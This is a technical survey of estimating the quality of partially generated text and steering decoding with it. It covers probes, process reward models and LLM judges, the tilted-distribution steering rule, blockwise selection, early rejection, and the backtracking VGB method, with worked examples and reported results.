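A separate scorer reads the text with its own network, so it can use information that the base model lacks, but it also needs its own memory and computation. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that most process reward models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The paper's own probe is a small network with fewer than 10 million. It reads the activations over a whole reasoning step, whereas a linear probe reads those at a single token.

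They tested how well each kind of estimator found wrong steps in solutions by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged steps that are wrong as the flagging threshold moves from strict to lenient. Random scores give an area roughly equal to the proportion of steps that are wrong, so the first row is the baseline.

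| Estimator | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Token probability | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Best process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Best probe | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The team trained the probe only on mathematics problems, using labels that Qwen3-8B produced by checking its own steps against the known answer. The probe matched the large scorer on mathematics and beat it on other subjects. The team's probes ran 2.6 to 25 times as fast as leading process reward models.

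The advantage mostly disappeared when the scores were used to pick one of several finished solutions. Selection by the same probe gave the right answer 62.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the best process reward models. With Qwen3-1.7B, in a mode where the model reasons at length before answering, the probe and token probability both reached 60.6%, and the best process reward model reached 63.0%. An advantage in finding wrong steps evidently doesn't ensure a similar advantage in choosing the best solution, so a builder should test an estimator on the task the system will use it for.

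A process reward model also does better than a small scorer on hard problems. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a scorer with about 2 million parameters on the activations at the end of each reasoning step. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it nearly matched a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, using about a hundred-thousandth of the computation. The larger model did better on harder sets, especially on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

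Li and Zhu's results also suggest that scores may be less reliable when they draw on a model's deliberation, which is all a live estimator can read until the answer begins. For Qwen3-4B, their scorer separated right from wrong solutions to the same problem with an AUC of 0.88 when it read only the final answer section, but 0.67 when it also read the preceding deliberation. They suggest that during deliberation a model may hold a wrong hypothesis for a while and then correct it, so activations from that stage reflect a temporary state.

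The two kinds of scorer complement each other, so combining them can help when the budget allows both. Ni and colleagues combined a probe with a process reward model, which raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.59 to 0.61 on one set of math problems and from 0.61 to 0.67 on another.

### A language model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads the text and gives a verdict. It follows a developer's written instructions, so it needs no training data. The verdict is usually more reliable if the judge reasons in writing first, but generating that reasoning takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) has the judge write several separate lines of reasoning about every step of a solution, which takes even more compute, and uses the disagreement among the resulting verdicts to estimate the judge's uncertainty.

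The base model can also score its own writing, even through a commercial interface. After Llama models had answered, Obeso and colleagues asked them whether a particular sentence contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, far below the probes. Fine-tuning the models for this question helped only slightly.

Stronger judges do better, but a good probe can come close. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with Google's Gemini models at recognising requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge had an error rate of 2.0%, while the chosen probe had 2.6% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This error rate gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. On unfinished dialogues, a linear probe in *Value Probes* (2026) ranked candidates about as well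 as a judge that called Claude Opus 4.8 three times per candidate.

A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole input had an error rate of 6.2% and missed 99% of the attacks inside very long inputs, because thousands of harmless tokens diluted the few harmful ones. The chosen probe, which takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3% of those attacks. The study covers requests, not model output, but averaging would hide one invented date in a long biography in the same way.

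A system can also combine a probe with a judge. Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide. In a system that scores text as it appears, the reader would then wait for the judge only at uncertain passages.

### Choosing by task

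For **factual prose**, a probe trained on long answers is the best choice for live use if the builder can read the model's activations. *Confidently Wrong* names token probabilities and the model's own judgement as the only options when the model belongs to another company. Obeso and colleagues' results suggest a third option, which is to pass the text through an open model and probe that one, though this means running a second model. Their probes typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUC on text that a different model had written. False claims about real people and events still need a check against sources, which a builder can reserve for passages where a mistake would do serious harm.

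For **step-by-step reasoning**, a probe is a good default if the service relies on one base model, since each new base model needs a new probe. A process reward model can score solutions from any model and is worth the extra resources on hard mathematics. If a program can check the final answer, as with code that has tests, the builder should use that check on finished solutions and use the estimator only to choose between unfinished ones.

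**Translation** has good training data, because professional annotators have marked errors phrase by phrase in thousands of translations. Koneru and colleagues trained a scorer on such data and measured how well its scores agreed with human ratings of English-to-German translations. Kendall's tau was 0.13 for the translation model's average log-probability, 0.26 for their scorer, and 0.31 for a leading scorer of finished translations. The leading scorer is therefore better for reranking, but it was not trained to score partial text. Koneru and colleagues' scorer can score partial text because it scores each token from the preceding text alone, and it can reuse its earlier computations. It has 7 billion parameters, as many as the translation model, so the team scores only the five most probable extensions of each prefix. If running a second model of that size takes too much compute, the translation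 model can estimate the quality of its own output, as in *Quality-Aware Translation Models*.

**Tone** is visible in the words themselves, so the estimator needs little knowledge of the world. Entropy doesn't help, because it can be low even when the text is rude. A small estimator trained on every prefix, such as Deng and Raffel's, is usually enough. A large judge is still useful for labelling the training examples, because the labelling only has to be done once.

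## Steering the next token or passage

Steering requires a rule that turns scores into new probabilities for the next token, such as Yang and Klein's multiplication. This rule also solves a more general problem, whose solution lets the builder set how strongly to steer.

### Deriving the rule

When developers train a model on human feedback, they usually look for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the base model. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use the same objective for steering:

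$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\beta$ is the price of each unit of KL divergence. Both terms are averages over texts drawn from $\pi$, so they combine into one:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all possible texts. Dividing it by its actual sum, $Z$, makes it one:

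$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. It is called the tilted distribution because it is the base model's distribution tilted towards high rewards. With $\beta = 1$, if one text's reward is 2 points higher than another's, tilting multiplies the ratio of the first text's probability to the second's by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

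Nobody can compute $Z$ for real text, since it sums over every possible output. But a model that writes one token at a time needs only the odds between the next tokens. Under $\pi^*$, the probability of a token is the combined probability of all the texts that continue through it, which gives

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le t}\right]$$

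The last factor is an average over the ways the base model might finish the text after that token. Suppose every finished text is either good, with a reward of 1, or bad, with a reward of 0. If $V$ is the chance that the finished text is good, the factor equals $1 + V(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the leading 1 becomes negligible and the factor becomes proportional to $V$. Sampling from the tilted distribution then means multiplying each next-token probability by the $V$ of the resulting prefix. The result is the base model's distribution with the bad outputs removed and the good ones scaled up, which is also what Bayes' rule gives for text known to be good.

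In practice, builders add logarithms instead of multiplying, and include a strength setting $w$:

$$\log \pi(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t) + w\log V(y_{\le t}) - \log C$$

The constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $w=0$ the base model writes as usual, and $w=1$ gives the rule just derived.

### Three tokens, worked through

Suppose the base model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chances of a good ending after them are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.09, which add up to 0.36, the chance of a good ending before the model chooses a token. Dividing each product by 0.36 gives the steered probabilities. For $w=2$, the calculation uses the squares of the chances of a good ending, which are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.81.

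| | Base model | Chance of a good ending | Steered, $w=1$ | Steered, $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Second token | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Third token | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Overall chance of a good ending | 36% | | 50% | 64% |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0 | | 0.17 | 0.61 |

The overall chances assume that the builder steers only this token and the base model writes the rest. Each increase in strength adds 14 percentage points to the overall chance, but the first raises the KL divergence by 0.17 and the second by another 0.44. Always choosing the third token would raise the chance to 90%, with a divergence of 2.30.

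If the values were exact and the builder also steered every later token, $w=1$ would be enough to make every output good. A token that ruined the text beyond repair would have a value of zero, so the model would never choose it. The whole output would then diverge from the base model by $-\log 0.36$, or about 1.02. A higher strength is useful mainly when the builder steers only a few tokens, or when the estimator gives good and bad prefixes scores that are too similar. Real estimators also make errors, which can build up when the builder steers every token.

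The right strength therefore has to be measured. As Khanov and colleagues raised the weight on the reward in ARGS, the average reward of the finished answers rose and then declined, even though the same reward model did both the steering and the measuring. They suspect that a high weight favours tokens that score well immediately over tokens that lead to a good answer. A builder should set $w$ by looking at finished outputs, preferably with a judge that was not used for steering.

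### What existing systems add to the log-probability

Deng and Raffel's Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) and ARGS both add $w$ times the score rather than $w$ times its logarithm. This multiplies the probability by $e^{w \cdot \text{score}}$. The two versions behave similarly for middling scores but differ when scores are very low. If one candidate has a 1% chance of a good ending and another has 2%, the logarithmic rule with $w=1$ doubles the second candidate's odds relative to the first. Adding the score directly with $w=2$ raises those odds by only 2%.

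An estimator that predicts the average reward introduces another approximation, because these systems exponentiate the average, while the exact rule averages the exponentials. In Rashid and colleagues' example, a risky prefix leads equally often to a reward of 6 or −6, and a safe prefix always leads to 4. An average-based system favours the safe prefix at every $\beta$. Under the exact rule, the risky and safe prefixes get factors of about 202 and 55 with $\beta=1$, which favours the risky one, and about 1.8 and 2.2 with $\beta=5$, which favours the safe one. The exact rule therefore gives more weight to the best continuation when the penalty on divergence is small, and comes closer to using the average when the penalty is large.

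The log form can also combine several scores, each with its own weight. Xu and colleagues used one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and changed the balance between them without retraining.

### The cost of scoring candidates

A builder who scores $k$ candidates at each of $m$ steps needs $km$ scores. If the builder scores ten candidates for each token of a 200-token answer, a scorer that rereads the whole answer every time processes 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 201,000 tokens. Deng and Raffel avoid this with a one-directional scorer, in which each token's computation depends only on earlier tokens. It processes only the ten new tokens at each step, or 2,000 in all. This takes more memory, and the amount grows with the number of candidates.

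A scorer of a given size adds proportionally less computation when the base model is larger. RAD's small scorer adds little to the computation of a very large model, but with GPT-2 Large, a much smaller one, it raised the total to 3.4 times that of unsteered writing.

Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, so both ARGS and RAD score only the $k$ most probable. Khanov and colleagues found little difference in average reward between 10 and 40 candidates, but too small a $k$ can remove most of the benefit. In the three-token example, setting $k=2$ excludes the third token from scoring. Steering between the remaining two gives a 37% chance of a good ending, barely better than the base model's 36%.

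A scorer with the same shape as a language model can rate the whole vocabulary at once. Xu and colleagues' autoregressive reward model computes a probability $\pi_r$ for every possible next token, and defines the reward of a text as the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. They train it on ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers. GenARM then samples from

$$\pi(y_t) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

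GenARM runs the base model and the reward model once each for every new token. Its formula only approximates sampling from the tilted distribution, because it leaves out the average effect of the rewards still to come. The reward model may learn to give low scores to tokens that lead to bad continuations, but its training objective doesn't require it.

GenARM still worked much better than ARGS, which scores partial answers with a reward model meant for finished ones. On 300 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's response 65% of the time and ARGS's 26% of the time. Against DPO, which trains the base model itself on preference data, GenARM won 48% and lost 45%. A reward model with 7 billion parameters could also steer a base model with 70 billion. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, this steering achieved more than 70% of the improvement that DPO got by training the large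 model.

Published timings disagree about how much time a scorer saves by rating the whole vocabulary at once. In Xu and colleagues' test, GenARM, which does this, took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, and ARGS took 7.7. In Rashid and colleagues' test, their own whole-vocabulary scorer, FaRMA, took 5 minutes to produce 100 summaries, and ARGS took 32. ARGS called its scorer nearly 600 times per summary, compared with 53 times for FaRMA. One likely reason for the disagreement is batching. A graphics processor can score ten candidates together in not much more time than one, so the number of calls alone doesn't reliably predict delay.

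### Steering a translation

Koneru and colleagues built their system from two copies of Tower, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. One copy translates, and they turned the other into a scorer by adding a small classifier and training it, together with low-rank adapters, on human annotations of translation errors. For each token, the scorer estimates the probability $q_i$ that the token is good, given the source text and the translation so far. Almost all tokens in the training data are good, so a scorer could do well by labeling every token good. To prevent this, the team gave bad tokens a weight of 0.95 in the loss and good tokens a weight of 0.05.

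To score a partial translation of $n$ tokens, the system averages the logarithms of these probabilities and combines the result with the translator's own average log-probability:

$$S = \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

Apart from the averaging, this is the log form of the steering rule with a strength of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Using logarithms makes a single bad token count more heavily than it would in a plain average. If nine tokens have a 0.98 probability of being good and a tenth has 0.05, the plain average is 0.89, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.73. Dividing by $n$ does not change the ranking of partial translations of equal length, but it stops the search from favouring short translations over long ones.

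The scorer rates the tokens already written, so it measures the quality of the partial text more than its value, meaning the expected quality of the finished text. In translation the two are close, because the model can't correct a wrong word later in the sentence.

The search keeps five partial translations at a time. At each step, the translator proposes the five most probable extensions of each, the scorer rates all 25, and the search keeps the five with the highest combined scores. The team chose the weight $\alpha$ by reranking finished translations from a validation set with different values, which takes far less compute than repeating the search for each value. The best weight for reranking may not be the best for steering, so more tuning might increase the gains.

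The table compares this search with reranking by XCOMET-XL, a leading scorer of finished translations. XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of that scorer, measures quality, and MetricX measures errors, so a lower MetricX score is better. The times are for translation from English to German.

| Method | XCOMET-XXL, English–German | MetricX, English–German | XCOMET-XXL, Chinese–English | Seconds per text |
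|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 86.93 | 2.52 | 88.91 | 5.2 |
| Reranking 25 candidates | 87.79 | 2.37 | 89.49 | 14.9 |
| Scoring during the search | 88.95 | 2.12 | 89.82 | 21.0 |
| Scoring during the search, then reranking the final 5 | 89.08 | 2.09 | 90.00 | |

The English texts were whole paragraphs and the Chinese ones were single sentences, which probably explains much of the difference in the gains. When Koneru and colleagues split the English paragraphs into sentences, scoring during the search lost most of its advantage over reranking. Its result fell from 88.95 to 88.06, while reranking's stayed about the same.

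Reranking struggles with long texts because the finished candidates cover only a small share of the possible versions. If a paragraph contains ten places where the translator has two options, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and 25 candidates cover about 2% of them. Beam search makes the coverage worse because its candidates often share the same opening. A scorer that acts during the search can correct each choice as it comes up.

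The team also trained the scorer on Tower's own mistakes, labelled automatically, instead of other systems' mistakes labelled by humans. The result was 88.76, slightly worse than before. Builders may therefore be able to use existing error data instead of collecting new examples for each translator, although the set of Tower's mistakes was small.

The gains also depend on which automatic metric measures them. On a smaller version of XCOMET, reranking whole paragraphs scored slightly higher than the search, at 86.56 against 86.36, but the reranker came from that same version and so favoured translations that the metric would score well. Koneru and colleagues say a human evaluation is still needed. Their scorer also treats all errors alike, so it can't choose a small slip over a serious mistranslation. The search took four times as long as ordinary beam search and 40% longer than reranking.

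### Choosing among whole passages

In blockwise selection, the builder repeatedly keeps the best of several short continuations. This limits how much the method can change the base model's behaviour. If the builder picks one of five continuations, no continuation can become more than five times as likely as it was, whereas a high strength setting can raise a rare token's probability much further.

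Mañas and colleagues steered image captions one sentence at a time. Their scorer rates how well a caption avoids mentioning objects that aren't in the image. Choosing the best of five candidates for each sentence produced captions with fewer invented objects than choosing the best of 30 whole captions. In the main test of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that describes images, 15.1% of the objects in ordinary captions were invented. Choosing among 30 candidates for each sentence reduced this to 4.5%.

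The captions also became less complete, mentioning 76% of the objects in the images, down from 81%. To counter this, the team added a second scorer that rewards coverage. When the two scorers had equal weight, the captions mentioned 79% of the objects in the images, and 5.3% of the objects they mentioned were invented.

Writing 30 candidates per sentence took 14.8 seconds per caption, compared with 1.35 seconds for ordinary writing. That is 11 times as long for about 30 times as much text, because the model wrote the candidates in parallel.

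A builder can also sample more candidates for some passages than for others. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* divides an answer into blocks of equal length and samples more candidates for the early ones, because the opening often determines the rest. For example, an answer to a harmful request may begin by refusing or by agreeing, and the rest usually follows from that. In the paper's example, a budget of twelve candidates is split 6, 3, 2 and 1 across four blocks, instead of 3 for each. Across eight models and four tasks, this schedule beat best-of-n with the same budget in 31 of 32 comparisons. GPT-4.1 judged the answers against those of the unsteered model. On school mathematics with Mistral-7B, the schedule's answers won 77% of the time and best-of-n's won 54%.

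Much of that gain may come from choosing block by block, since best-of-n chooses only once. The uneven schedule made a smaller difference. In a version that kept several partial answers at once, it won 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points more comparisons than an even schedule. Results were best when each block had 40% to 60% as many candidates as the block before it. Steeper cuts left too few candidates for the later blocks, and gentler cuts left too few for the first.

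As evidence for starting with more candidates, the paper reports that the variance of the scores fell by 46% from the first block to the second and by over 75% by the fourth. Extra candidates help less when the candidates differ less. But a rough calculation suggests that the falling variance alone doesn't justify the schedule. If the standard deviations in the four blocks are 1, 0.73, 0.6 and 0.5, the scores follow a normal curve, and the gains from each block add up, then choosing the best of 3 every time gains about 2.4 points, and choosing the best of 6, 3, 2 and 1 gains about 2.2. The schedule's advantage in the experiments therefore probably comes from the lasting effect of a good opening. Tasks in which the ending matters most may need a different schedule, and the paper mentions plot twists and the final return statement of a program.

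### Dropping weak candidates early

Early rejection starts many full answers at once and drops the lowest-scoring ones as the model writes. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) introduced the idea to reduce the computation that best-of-n needs. Suppose a model starts 16 answers of 400 tokens each and drops the lower-scoring half after 100, 200 and 300 tokens. It writes 1,600 tokens in the first stage, then 800, 400 and 200, for a total of 3,000 instead of the 6,400 needed to finish all 16. Unlike blockwise selection, early rejection never tries several continuations of the same opening, so the final answer is one of the original 16.

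The first cut may drop the answer that would have finished best. How often this happens depends on how well early scores predict final ones. If early scores put 71% of pairs in the right order, as in the test of first blocks in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, the best answer would fall in the lower half roughly one time in ten, assuming normally distributed scores. With 60% of pairs in the right order, close to what Xie and colleagues found after 50 tokens, it would happen nearly three times in ten. Losing the best answer does little harm if the runner-up is almost as good, but a builder with a weak estimator should still make the first cut later or keep more than half.

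### Token, sentence or block

Whether it takes less compute to score single tokens or blocks depends on the size of the scorer. Suppose an answer has 400 tokens and one unit of compute is the base model's work on one token. Scoring ten candidates at each token takes 400 units for the writing, and the scorer processes 4,000 tokens. Writing five candidates for every block takes 2,000 units, and the scorer processes 2,000 tokens. If the scorer is as large as the base model, the totals are 4,400 units for single tokens and 4,000 for blocks. If it is a hundredth of the size, they are 440 and 2,020, so scoring single tokens takes far less compute when the scorer is small. A judge that must write out each verdict is practical only for sentences or blocks, because there are far fewer of them to judge.

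The unit also has to be long enough to show what the score measures. Scoring single tokens works for properties that depend on word choice, such as politeness or the right form of a German adjective, if the estimator was trained on partial texts. It also suits text that streams to a reader, who would otherwise wait for every candidate to reach the end of a passage. A factual claim needs at least a phrase, since "born in" is neither true nor false. For captions and factual prose, the end of a sentence is a natural place to score, and it avoids penalizing a text for stopping in the middle of a word. For mathematics, it is the end of a reasoning step, where process reward models are trained to score. Blocks of fixed length are simpler to run in parallel and work for text without clear boundaries, but the estimator then has to score text cut off at arbitrary points.

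Steering with units longer than a token only requires sampling continuations from a given prefix. It therefore also works through a commercial interface that hides token probabilities, as long as the customer can supply the start of the answer.

Some methods score segments of varying length. CARDS (2024) ends each segment where the base model becomes uncertain and resamples the segment until its score is high enough. In Rashid and colleagues' dialogue test, its average reward was 1.92, compared with 1.41 for ARGS, and it took less time. But its ten answers to the same prompt were very similar, with an average overlap of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for the base model. Measuring this overlap as well as the reward is useful when an application needs varied output, such as creative writing.

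## How small scoring errors add up, and what backtracking repairs

Steering token by token produces exactly the intended distribution if the estimator gives the true value of every prefix. Real estimators are approximate, and steering relies on them at every token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses two small examples to show how errors that look harmless can distort a long output. It then proposes VGB, a method that sometimes deletes the latest token and continues from the shorter prefix.

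### A scorer that slightly favours one letter

A base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a text is acceptable only if it contains no c. Each remaining letter has a two-thirds chance of being allowed, so a prefix with no c and $k$ letters remaining has value $(2/3)^k$. Ideal steering never writes c and picks a and b equally often.

Suppose the scorer gives every prefix its correct value, except that it overrates prefixes ending in *a* by 10%. At each step, *a* and *b* then have weights of 1.1 and 1, so the share of *a* rises from 50% to 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%.

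| Length of text | Expected a's, ideal | Expected a's, flawed scorer | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 4.8 |

The surplus grows in proportion to the text's length, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that length. Someone guessing from a single text which of the two scorers steered it would be right about 59% of the time at 100 letters and 99% at 10,000. Every text still obeys the rule against c, but the scoring errors distort how often each acceptable text appears.

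Total variation distance measures this damage on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is about 0.19 at 100 letters and 0.98 at 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in this example the distance grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it nears 1, where $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's relative error and $H$ is the length.

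Other scorers of the same accuracy can't do much worse. If every score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value, each token adds at most $(\log(1+\varepsilon))^2/2$ to the KL divergence from the ideal distribution. Adding this up over $H$ tokens and applying Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation distance in terms of KL divergence, gives

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{H}\,\log(1+\varepsilon)$$

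This is tighter than the paper's general bound, which grows with $H$ itself. By this formula, keeping the distance below 0.1 requires scores within 2% of the truth for 100 tokens and within 0.2% for 10,000.

The errors add up because the scorer's score for a prefix, unlike the true value, does not equal the average of its scores one token later. It gives a prefix ending in b a score of $v$ but gives the extensions of that prefix an average score of $1.05v$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when scores obey this averaging rule everywhere, the distance from the ideal depends on the scores' accuracy and not on the length of the text. Scores obey the rule automatically if they are computed as the probability that a separately trained language model gives the text, divided by the probability that the base model gives it. Estimators trained by regression on rollouts are not guaranteed to obey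 it.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, study how much scoring inconsistency is tolerable. Their main method, particle filtering, extends many partial answers in parallel and repeatedly copies them at random, favoring those with higher scores. For answers of $T$ steps, they prove that the amount of computation stays manageable if the inconsistency at each step is at most about $1/T$, and that larger inconsistencies can make it grow exponentially with $T$. This may be because inconsistencies compound. Over 100 steps, an inconsistency of 5% per step in the same direction can make an early score wrong by a factor of 131, while 1% per step limits the factor to 2.7. They also prove that steering a single text in one pass can't reach arbitrary accuracy unless the scorer is perfect.

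### A scorer that is right one token late

The other example has only the letters 0 and 1, which the base model writes equally often. Each 1 earns a small reward, which raises the share of ones to 73% in the tilted distribution. The scorer runs one letter late, so it gives each prefix the true value of the prefix without its last letter. Both candidates for the next letter therefore get the same score, and steering changes nothing. A text of 100 letters contains about 50 ones instead of 73, although every score is within a factor of 2 of the true value.

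The same scorer becomes informative one letter later. Its score is then 2.7 times as high if the earlier letter was a 1 rather than a 0. Ordinary steering can no longer use this information, because it never goes back to change a letter.

Rohatgi and colleagues also built a task in which such a delay arises from training. The base model writes bits in groups of four, and the fourth bit is 0 only if the other three contain an even number of ones. A text is correct if every fourth bit is 0. The third bit therefore determines whether a group can be correct, but small networks learn to read the fourth bit long before they learn to count the ones in the other three. At that stage, a scorer does no better than chance at each third bit, so steering in one pass would get ten groups right about once in 1,024 attempts. VGB found correct texts faster, even when measured by running time, and its advantage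 grew with the length of the text.

### A walk that can go backwards

VGB treats the possible prefixes as a tree. The empty text is the root, each branch adds one token, and the finished texts are the leaves. Ordinary steering walks from the root to a leaf without turning back. VGB can also step back towards the root, which deletes the last token. From a prefix $y$, the moves have these weights:

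$$\text{write token } z:\ \ \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid y)\,\hat V(yz) \qquad\qquad \text{delete the last token}:\ \ \hat V(y)$$

Here $\hat V$ is the estimator's score, and VGB picks a move at random in proportion to the weights. The weights for writing are the same as in ordinary steering. VGB can only write at the root and only delete at a leaf. The version Rohatgi and colleagues analyse also pauses at half of its steps, a technical device that makes the walk settle into a stable distribution.

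Not counting pauses, VGB with the late scorer deletes a 0 with probability 65% and a 1 with probability 41%. The walk therefore keeps more 1s, although the scorer never helps it choose a 1. With the scorer that overrates a, VGB still writes a more often than b, but it also deletes a more often (51.2%, compared with 48.8% for b).

In the long run these effects cancel exactly. When each weight is multiplied by the base model's probability of the prefix where the move starts, the result is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(yz)\hat V(yz)$ both for writing $z$ after $y$ and for deleting it again. The walk can therefore settle into a state where it crosses every branch equally often in both directions. The time it then spends at a finished text is proportional to the text's base probability times its final score, whatever the scores of shorter prefixes. Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced a simpler form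 of this walk in 1989 to turn rough counts of a problem's solutions into nearly uniform samples of them.

### What the guarantee assumes and what it costs

The strongest guarantee requires an exact reward for finished texts, such as the result of a test that a program can run, and prefix scores that are all within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. VGB can then get as close to the tilted distribution as the builder likes, in a number of steps that grows with $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$, so longer texts take more steps but are no less accurate.

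The $H^2$ comes from frequent deletions. With a perfect scorer, the weight for deleting equals the total weight for writing, so VGB deletes as often as it writes. It therefore needs about 10,000 moves to first reach a length of 100 tokens. It may also stop on an unfinished prefix and have to be run again, which raises the total to about $H^3$. A variant that spends more time at finished texts brings the total back to $H^2$. Letting each move write or delete a whole sentence also reduces the number of moves. Twenty sentences need only about 400, but VGB must then sample candidate sentences at each move because it can't list them all.

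Without an exact final reward, VGB can't reach the tilted distribution, but its errors don't build up with length the way they do in ordinary steering. A weaker guarantee covers scores that are accurate only on average over ideal outputs. It limits how far VGB can lower the probability of most good answers below what it should be, and the number of steps grows with $H^5$.

Both guarantees depend on relative error, whereas the usual regression loss measures absolute error. Suppose only one string of 40 bits is acceptable, and the scorer gives 0 to every prefix of up to 20 bits. The true values of those prefixes are at most about one in a million, so the absolute error is tiny, but the builder would have to guess the first 20 bits.

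### Tests on brackets and Python code

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model to write balanced strings of round and square brackets, mostly square ones. They gave it an opening of only round brackets, which it completed correctly 2.8% of the time. They trained a scorer on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 outputs with each method, without checking the finished strings. A step is one candidate token written or, for VGB, one move.

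| Method | Correct | Different correct outputs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Ordinary token-by-token steering | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Sampling among 32 blocks of eight tokens by score | 69.3% | 132 | 544 |
| Best of eight candidates at every token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Always taking the best candidate gave slightly more correct outputs than VGB, but nearly all of them were repeats. The momentum variant tends to keep moving in the same direction, which saves most of the steps, but it did about as well as ordinary steering on a separate measure of how well outputs matched the intended distribution.

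The team made that comparison on 12 difficult openings, with an exact check on the finished strings. They compared the positions of opening brackets in each method's outputs with those in correct completions by the base model. VGB had a lower error than ordinary steering on all 12 openings, with an average of 0.25 against 0.39. But a builder who has an exact check can also get exactly the right distribution by running the base model repeatedly until an output passes. That took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. VGB also needs scores for the candidates at each move, so it saves only a modest amount of computation on strings this short. The case for VGB is stronger on long texts, where a fully correct output from the unsteered model can be exponentially rare.

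Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, was used to generate Python test cases for a function that adds an item to a list. Measured against the base model's valid test cases, the error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.75 with VGB and 92.20 with ordinary steering, with standard errors of about 8 and 7. The share of distinct test cases was nearly the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%. VGB produced more valid test cases than ordinary steering when the scorer used activations averaged over everything written so far, but not when it used only those at the last token.

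In these experiments, the team stopped each walk at the first finished text. This shortcut saves time, but the theory does not cover it, and it can bias the result.

### Sampling in proportion to the score or searching for its maximum

VGB samples prefixes with weights proportional to their scores, whereas a search method such as beam search keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Rohatgi and colleagues chose sampling partly to preserve the variety of the base model's outputs, and they show that it can also find better answers.

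In the example, with a length of 20 bits, a text that starts with 1 always gets a reward of about 0.002. A text that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten bits are all 0 and no reward otherwise, so its average reward is about 0.001. Unless it keeps more than 512 prefixes, a beam search guided by the exact averages drops every text that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of about 0.002. Sampling in proportion to the same averages starts with 0 a third of the time. Those texts always get the full reward, so the average reward is about a third. The example depends on scoring each prefix by its average outcome; if the scorer used the value of the best continuation instead, beam search would find a text with a reward of 1 every time.

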